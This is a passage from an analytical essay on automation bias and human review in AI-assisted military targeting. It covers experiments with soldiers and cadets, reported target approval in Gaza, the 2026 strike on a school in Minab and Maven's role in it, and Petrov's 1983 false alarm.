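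The finding about trust is hard to dismiss, because the participants belonged to the army whose behaviour is in dispute and the interface resembled one that army uses. But it concerns only relative trust. Suppose soldiers approve 80% of strikes when a human analyst recommends them and 70% of the same strikes when software does, while a careful review would approve only 60%. The soldiers trust the software less than the analyst, but they rely too much on both. To find out whether reviewers check targets well enough, researchers must include some targets known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject.

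Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the gap but not its size, which also matters. If soldiers approve only two fewer strikes in every hundred when the advice comes from a machine, their aversion will protect very few people from the system's mistakes.

It is also unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement. More detail may have helped participants tell which recommendations were sound, or it may only have reassured them. In the civilian experiments described earlier, explanations often made people agree with an AI more, whether it was right or wrong. If an army adds explanations to its targeting software because its officers reject too much advice, those officers could also approve more bad strikes.

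### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

Another pair of experiments does include advice known to be wrong. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in 2024. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

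After answering, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. About half of the advice, chosen at random, was wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew least about AI to be the most averse to it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew more to rely on it about as much as they should. The results broadly followed this pattern, which resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to be overconfident. Very few participants were at the expert end of the range, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

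In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

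| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds in the first row, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the rate of following wrong advice looks about half as large as it was. The figure in the last row is more useful because Kahn and colleagues estimated it from only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and skill at the task. By either measure, the cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

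The cadets were also far better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of the effect of this difference, but perhaps not all. The public also took part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology.

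The third row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe it as rejecting correct advice, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. But a participant who had already given the right answer had no reason to change it when the AI agreed. They say that they looked at cases where the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine rounds, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the table has 516.

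A rough estimate that counts only the rounds in which the AI disagreed with the cadets suggests calibrated reliance more than widespread aversion. Suppose that the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and that the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as during practice. Right advice would then have contradicted a wrong answer in about 59 rounds, and the cadets accepted it in 29, or about half. Wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer in about 199 rounds, and the cadets followed it in 20, or 10%. They would thus have been about five times as likely to follow the AI when it was right as when it was wrong. The cadets may have done worse under time pressure than during practice, so the true figures could differ considerably.

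The cadets treated the AI and the human analyst much the same. Averaged over right and wrong advice, they changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adviser's record mattered more to them. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good judgement. In most real situations it would be, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the one still in testing.

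Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* did prefer human advice, perhaps because they were deciding whether to kill people, while the cadets were only naming aircraft. Their preference was strongest when a strike would do a lot of damage to civilians.

The aircraft task could measure only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In targeting, a missing warning may be just as dangerous. If the occupancy estimate wrongly shows green, nothing prompts the analyst to look for families still in the building.

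### Shoot or hold fire

In 2024, 81 trainee officers took part in the Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger came near the team, and could fire by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed them to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. In some clips the stranger had a rifle or another gun, and in others a camera or a phone.

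Some of the clips had labels like those image-recognition software puts on objects. The researchers made some labels correct and others wrong. Neither kind significantly changed how often participants made the right decision.

In one series, participants made enough mistakes that correct labels could have helped. In the sharper version of that series, the published estimates imply that they made the right choice about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, so they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label might have raised the 29% to about 38% without the study detecting it, given the margin of error, but participants would still have shot most of the people carrying cameras. In the other series they were right about 95% of the time, which left little room for labels to improve their accuracy.

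Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons why the labels had so little influence. The briefing had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. They point out that both sides in the debate about military AI assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. Optimists expect it to prevent mistakes and pessimists expect soldiers to blame it for them, but neither would happen if soldiers ignored it.

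This seems most likely where a soldier can see what the software is describing. An analyst can't check a name from Lavender this way, because no photograph shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. If the analyst doesn't believe the score, he has to look for other intelligence, which takes time that the army may not allow.

### Quotas, fatigue and orders

The experiments test how one person weighs one recommendation, whereas the reports from Gaza describe an organisation that changed its rules so that it could approve more targets, so their findings can differ without contradicting each other. A soldier can distrust Lavender and still approve its list in seconds if a commander has already authorised the list. Kahn and colleagues accept that if commanders write procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the harm comes from those commanders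 and not from automation bias in the individual.

The working conditions were also very different. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australians watched about four minutes of film. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each person gets through 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, 144 of those names are errors. People are worse at noticing errors when errors are rare, and the West Point cadets were given advice that was wrong half the time. None of the participants had a quota to fill or had been awake all night.

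RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to a probable mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and analysts' fatigue. The experiments give some reason to doubt that automation bias was a cause, or at least the main one, but they provide almost no evidence about pressure or fatigue. They therefore cannot refute the claim that officers approved targets with hardly any checking. Nor does a 20-second approval prove that the officer trusted the machine's recommendation.

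A comparison of labelled sources also has limited relevance to senior commanders who did not know where a target had come from, because an officer can be averse to an algorithm only if he knows he is dealing with one. If Dwoskin's sources are right, the IDF's reports removed the information that made the participants in *Black Box Warfare* more cautious.

Participants may also behave better because researchers are watching them, as another reader commented on Schneier's post. In the field, officers can instead face pressure to approve targets, since one who rejects too many may have to explain this to a superior who wants more.

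An army could settle much of the argument with its own records. If the software logs when an analyst opens and closes each file, the logs would show how long reviews took and how many recommendations analysts rejected. A rejection rate that fell towards the end of each shift would suggest fatigue. If it dropped on the day the army stopped requiring a second source, the rule change would be the more likely cause. Logs alone cannot show whether the rejections were correct, so the army would also have to investigate a sample of strikes afterwards. IEMed lists a lack of such assessments among the concerns about the IDF's systems, and without them the army doesn't know what share of Lavender's errors its analysts catch.

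Researchers could also make their experiments more like analysts' real work. They could give analysts 500 recommendations over a full shift, plant 50 wrong ones among them, and set a quota for half of the analysts. This would measure how much of their caution people keep when tired and rushed.

### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky considers another danger more serious than wrong targets, and it would remain even if every recommendation were correct. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and permit attacks on enemy forces, but they do not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. In an article, Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that software that finds targets quickly removes this last limit and brings the conduct of war closer to the maximum the law allows. Shereshevsky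 says this is a theoretical argument, not an experimental finding.

He gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If the army strikes them all and each strike kills two civilians, the traditional process leads to 200 civilian deaths a year and the AI system to 36,500. The example assumes that the law would accept two deaths per strike as proportionate to the military gain. Because the law judges each attack separately, each strike is as lawful as before, although the total number of deaths is more than 180 times as high.

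Better reviewers would not prevent this. A reviewer who caught every unlawful target and approved every lawful one, with *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, would approve all 18,250 strikes. To reduce the total, someone would have to refuse correct, lawful targets, and a person checking recommendations one at a time has no reason to do that.

Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the IDF, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Two people told Dwoskin that the target bank ran low early in the war and that Gospel refilled it, which allowed the bombing to continue without interruption. If they are right, a shortage of targets would have limited the bombing had the IDF not used Gospel.

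Besides the change in the number of targets, Abraham's earlier investigation for +972, *Israel’s Calculated Bombing of Gaza Reveals Mass Murder Intent*, points to wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian casualties. According to Mimran, the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant in 2014. The human rights organisation Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimonies, puts the figure in this war at about 15 for a single low-ranking Hamas member. People set those limits and could have raised them without any AI, but a higher limit does more harm when it applies to more targets.

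Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army fighting with deep hostility in a crowded city would cause much less destruction without such systems, or would use all its human capacity to the same end. Supporters expect the systems to reduce the harm. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. The war had lasted 14 months when he was quoted, which does not support his claim, though nobody can know how long it would have lasted without the systems. Mimran, who thinks that Western armies must adopt these tools, said that they had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality.

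Shereshevsky and Shany discuss, as one remedy, tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume an attack illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or could allow these strikes only against high-value targets. But armies would disagree about who counts as high-value, and each would be tempted to stretch the term. A fixed limit would also reward a defender who moves fighters and weapons in among civilians, since that could push any strike on them over the limit.

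## The strike on the school in Minab

Reporters have followed one wrong target in Iran through nearly every stage of review, whereas accounts of target review in Gaza mostly describe typical practice, such as how long officers spent on each name. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A father who had come to collect his sons, aged 7 and 8, told the Washington Post that a teacher was phoning other parents when the attack began. Both boys died. The Post's article of 11 March, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), drew on more than a dozen anonymous sources.

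The school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once belonged to the base. According to a New York Times article of 11 March, which the Oman Observer carried as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), satellite images show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

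Published counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In March, Iranian officials put the toll at at least 175. In July, Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* quoted Iranian state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults killed. The 168 may be a total mistaken for a count of children, since Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) had given it as the minimum for everyone killed. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead in September, 123 of them children. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. That count comes from *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on Crust News, a small site hostile to the Trump administration.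 The UN's and the prosecutor's counts are probably the most reliable, because they nearly agree and an Iranian prosecutor has little reason to understate the toll.

### How Maven turns data into a target

The US military planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software made by the defence company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack, including the direction and the munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions in a March talk covered by the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. According to the Post, Maven also suggested targets during preparations for the war, gave their coordinates and ranked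 them by importance. In the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) compares choosing targets in Maven to ordering from a food-delivery app.

The role of Anthropic's language model, Claude, is less clear. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents for Maven. The Times article says that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), listed "target identification" among Claude's uses. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts specifically connects Claude with the school. Anthropic and Palantir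 declined to comment to the Post. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.

People still had to approve every target. A former senior defence official told the Post that the procedure is the same whether or not AI suggested the target. Someone nominates it, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, signs it off. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

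That approval does not necessarily test whether the intelligence is true. If a file describes a target as a naval facility, a lawyer can correctly conclude that the law permits attacking such a facility, even if that description is wrong. A separate step, target vetting, checks the description's accuracy, but The Decoder reports that US doctrine makes it optional. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them.

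### Chances to stop the strike

The mistake began with an old database entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a list of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating it. One of the Post's sources said the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA itself or Centcom's intelligence staff. Specialists choose such targets years in advance. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said an entry may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike.

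The DIA had focused on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had given Iran's navy less attention. It sent Centcom an entry that still labelled the school as a military target, and Centcom's officers used that entry to set the coordinates. Officers are expected to check older entries against newer data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. In March, the people briefed on the investigation could not explain why nobody had checked this one.

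The database itself was slow to update. It dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder, and its automated replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing faults in 2020.

Old imagery does not fully explain the error. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The school had its own entrances by about 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. If that date is right, a reviewer who looked closely at even the outdated images could have found signs of a school.

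Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what formal procedure an analyst has for reporting a doubt. Such reviews can do harm, because a target that several people have confirmed looks better supported than one that nobody has checked since it entered the database.

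Commanders also had a more direct warning. CNN reported on 7 July that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts that some of the intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. Three sources said that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began. Centcom did not answer the outlet's request for comment.

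If CNN's sources are right, this was the clearest chance to prevent the strike. The commanders only had to hold back the targets with an alert until someone had looked at a recent image, which required no knowledge of Minab. But CNN did not report how many targets had an alert, and if hundreds did, the alerts would have been little help in identifying which entries were wrong.

The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection staff. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an internal report showing that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Cooper said that Centcom's own civilian-harm team had gone from ten people to one. Air Force Times, relying on Politico, places both cuts in February 2026, but the centre's annual report is better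 evidence for when it lost its staff. In September, Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school before the strike, and linked this to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

More specialists might not have been enough, because they can stop a strike only if commanders send them the target and wait for their answer. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out, said the centre now had little or no influence on operations. A serving official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

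The Russian newspaper Vedomosti summarised Bloomberg's September report in *Bloomberg* (2026), dated 20 September. The summary lists three causes found by the internal investigation: outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had renewed in time, and excessive trust in AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a fuller account. People involved in the review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the targets it recommended for the first day, and that some Centcom personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

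On the facts reported, Maven's recommendation may have added no evidence for the strike. People had entered the building in a database as a military site, and Maven took in that record and returned the site with coordinates and a priority. Staff might reasonably have assumed that such an advanced system would flag stale data. An officer who then counted the database entry and the recommendation as two reasons to strike would have counted the same old judgement twice. The same error occurs when labellers vote after all copying one chatbot.

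CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts describe opposite mistakes. The staff who trusted Maven's recommendation made an error of commission, while the commanders who bypassed the alerts rejected a correct automated warning. The commanders' mistake resembles algorithm aversion, but they reportedly acted out of haste rather than distrust of the software. Training officers to be more sceptical of computers might have helped with the recommendation but would have given them another reason to dismiss the alerts.

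### Eighty-six seconds per target

The scale of the first day makes haste easy to understand. If one person had to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, each would get 86.4 seconds. Longer checks need more people:

| Time spent on each target | Total work for 1,000 targets | People working at any moment over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 3.5 |
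| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 83 |

With eight-hour shifts, 83 people working at any moment means a staff of about 250.

The real schedule was less extreme, because planners had prepared many of the targets earlier. The United States had spent decades building target lists for a possible war with Iran. Israel's military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and one of the Post's sources said planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally recheck a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spreading the work over 48 hours halves the number of people needed at any moment, so vetting each target for two hours would take about 42 people at a time.

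Many targets would not need two hours each. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 had recent files that an analyst could confirm in ten minutes each, while 200 had old files that needed two hours each. The recent files would take 133 hours and the old ones 400, which would require about 22 analysts working around the clock for one day. This seems feasible, since the DIA and the imagery agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with combatant commands, according to the Times, although those analysts had other work. Commanders could have used the alerts described by CNN to decide which files to put in the slower group.

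The school was also unusually easy to find. It had an official website, and Reuters found the school in a listing of Iranian businesses. A reviewer who asked what the building was now would have needed very little time or expertise to find out. A five-minute internet search for every target would have taken three or four people one day. The same search would be less useful for a warehouse that had become a shelter a week earlier, or for any place without an online presence.

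The Americans also did not face the kind of deadline a Patriot crew does. The school was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel decided when to start the war. If Centcom had left doubtful buildings off the first day's list, it could have struck them later if they proved to be military. Waiting does give an enemy time to move equipment once the bombing begins, which is a reason to vet the most valuable sites first.

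Centcom kept up a high pace after the first day. By 11 March it had hit 5,500 targets, an average of about 460 a day. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by The Decoder, warned in March that mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

### Old data or too much speed

Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as a common human error in wartime. On 18 March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists. They said a site like the Minab base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen long in advance, whereas the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought an AI system would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared old and new images or searched the internet.

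A 1999 strike closely resembles the one in Minab and supports the argument about data, since militaries did not yet use language models. The CIA gave the military wrong targeting information based on old maps, and an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site.

But Albergotti's evidence mostly concerns how targeting normally works. The experts he interviewed described what reviewers would usually have done in the last two days, but did not know whether they did it in this case. The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's later report that Maven recommended the site. Software could have compared the images, but apparently either no one used it for that or no one acted on the result.

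Other people familiar with the process told the Post that the campaign's speed and scale may have left older targets without fresh vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the paper that more pressure to find targets requires more checks on whether they are legitimate. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could hardly find people to fill the jobs.

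Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, blames the Pentagon more than the technology. It argues that the United States had been working to prevent mistakes like this strike until the Pentagon dropped its efforts to reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take every feasible precaution.

The reported evidence supports a combination of these explanations. People created the wrong entry and left it uncorrected for years, probably before Maven had any part in planning the war. But target lists always contain some mistakes, and the final reviews exist to find them. According to Bloomberg, Maven cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Commanders could have used the time saved to vet the list more thoroughly, but CNN's sources say they hurried instead.

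No one can say whether the school would have survived a slower campaign. Planners working by hand might have chosen fewer sites for the first day and left this one out, or they might have copied the same wrong entry, just as the CIA copied a wrong one in 1999. The evidence that Centcom's staff trusted Maven too much is weaker than the evidence that the data was bad. It comes from anonymous people describing an unpublished investigation, and no one has reported how often the staff rejected a recommendation.

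On 23 October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision to strike the school. That is probably true, and every account of the procedure agrees with it. But that person may still not have known that the file was old, and may have had no quick way to find out. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

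### Using AI to check targets that people approved

Some targeting experts want to use AI to check targets that people have already approved. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

The software could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose ten of 1,000 approved targets are out of date, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the 990 sound ones. Analysts would check about 59 flagged targets, but the tenth outdated target would still get through. At two hours per target, the checks would take 118 hours, or five people working round the clock for a day, compared with 83 people to vet the entire list.

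Such a check would need information from outside the target database. Software that read only the database would have found the label "military" and raised no flag. Public maps are more independent, but they can also be out of date, and an enemy who knew about the check could add a false school to them. Analysts might also make errors of omission by taking the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid.

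Above all, somebody has to act on the warnings. The target platform reportedly contained correct warnings about old intelligence, which commanders bypassed. A better detector would not change that unless each warning blocked the target until a named person had checked it and recorded the reason for releasing it.

The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative in agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. The Decoder regards the initiative as a move towards such checks, but does not report that any such check is in use or how many wrong targets one has caught.

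Before the strike, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was already developing an AI assistant to help the military's civilian-harm staff analyse data on civilians in an area. In an Army exercise, a prototype reportedly cut the time needed to produce assessments by 97%, which would reduce ten hours of work to 18 minutes. That figure doesn't measure how many schools or clinics the assessments identified correctly. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool, developed with Maven's help, gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

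The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded its use of Maven. Air Force Times reports that in March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it an official programme of record and pushed for all the armed services to adopt it by September. The civilian protection centre still had nine staff in July. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) reports that by November Palantir was stressing civilian protection in its sales pitch.

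### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted an initial version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. In June President Trump said he did not think the missile was American, although the military's preliminary inquiry had found in March that it was. In July more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

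Cohen reported on 16 July that the military had also skipped a standard review. Within a week of the Minab strike, analysts had completed the first stage of assessment, which establishes whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. The DIA usually carries out a later stage, examining all the relevant images and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay since April to the need to examine failures going back years.

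Centcom also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews, so commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could not use it to avoid a similar mistake. The military had few means of finding out about other errors in this war. Cooper said in May that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions had been used. Airwars, a British monitoring group, has recorded hundreds of incidents in which civilians were reportedly harmed. Without investigations of those reports, nobody can estimate what share of the approved targets were wrong.

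In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Crust News, the mission described the school as "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the military's own report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October, and the report still appears to be unpublished. If published, it could show whether Centcom vetted the school before the strike, and whether the person who gave final approval could see the warning about old intelligence.

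## Advice to leaders in an international crisis

When a president decides whether to threaten another country, attack it or wait, the right choice depends on what the other government intends and how it will react, and the president's own decision can change both. A photograph can't settle that choice, though a recent one could have shown Centcom's officers that the building in Minab was a school.

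### How software could enter the crisis room

AI can influence a leader's decision in a crisis long before anyone asks it for advice. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, describe software that spots enemy vehicles in images, software that finds patterns in an enemy's movements or messages, and software that does the work of senior analysts by setting out likely scenarios and recommending a response. The possible future uses listed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) include summarising documents and predicting an adversary's moves.

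The US military is already developing tools that recommend a response. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to draft military plans, propose courses of action and test them in automated wargames. The Pentagon planned to deploy it first at its commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and a president often chooses among options that such commands have prepared.

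Suppose satellites show a rival's missile units leaving their bases. A decision-support system summarises 400 intelligence reports and puts the chance of an attack within 48 hours at 80%. It ranks three options for the president, who has ten minutes to decide: publicly threaten a strike, phone the rival's leader, or wait. It puts the threat first because it predicts that the rival will back down.

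| What the system reports | What staff can do in ten minutes | What they still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Missile units have left their bases | Look at the images and the times on them | Why the units left |
| 400 reports support the assessment | Ask how many separate sources the reports have | Whether the main source is wrong or lying |
| An attack is 80% likely | Ask how often past forecasts of 80% came true | Whether this crisis resembles the earlier ones |
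| The rival will back down | Ask specialists on that country if they agree | How the rival will really react |

The checks in the first two rows are well worth making. If all 400 reports come from one intercepted phone call, the president has only one piece of evidence. The forecasts are much harder to test. By the usual statistical standards, a president would need the results of roughly 40 comparable crises to distinguish a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. Few presidents will see more than a handful, and Müller and colleagues point out that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy.

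People may also be unable to tell afterwards whether the advice was good. If the president strikes first, nobody can establish whether the rival would have attacked. If the president waits and nothing happens, the forecast of an attack may have been wrong, or the rival may have changed its mind. Müller and colleagues contrast this with encryption, which has clearly failed if the enemy reads the message. Nobody can calculate *c* or *s*, as defined earlier, for a president, because nobody can sort the recommendations into right and wrong ones.

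### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

A warning that missiles are in the air is easier to test than a prediction of what a government will do. The Soviet Union's ring of ground radars could detect warheads only as they rose above the horizon, which gave its leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond. According to armscontrol.ru, the country had recently added satellites to extend this to about 30 minutes.

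Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in the bunker that monitored those satellites, and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. The system went on to report five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the warning was real. The computer had already alerted the general staff automatically, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, so he could not withhold the alarm. He could only tell his superiors not to believe it, and he took less than five minutes to decide that it was false.

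Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's main reasons. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, he doubted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* adds that a separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles.

The number of missiles was probably the best evidence Petrov had in the first minutes. Suppose a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely before he considered that number. If a real attack would show as few as five missiles one time in 100, and a false alarm would do so half the time, the odds became 50 to 1 against an attack. The lack of radar detections added little at that stage, because real missiles would not yet have risen into view, but it became strong evidence later. According to a press article held by the National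 Security Archive, Petrov could not relax until about 23 minutes had passed and the missiles would have landed.

The count of five missiles came from the computer that raised the alarm, but Petrov already knew how a nuclear war would probably start. That knowledge and the ground radars were independent of the fault. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight towards the satellite. A second satellite of the same kind in a similar position might have given the same false reading, but a ground radar would not have.

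Petrov was less certain than this calculation suggests. In an interview in the Los Angeles Times article *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had no time to think about starting a world war and concentrated on whether the computer was reliable. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, said in the same article that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. Petrov correctly warned his superiors that their new system had failed, but he did not single-handedly prevent a war if Dvorkin is right.

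Like the single verdict of "hostile" discussed earlier, a message such as "nuclear attack, 92% likely" would have hidden the count of five and the disagreement between satellites and radars.

### Early wargames with language models

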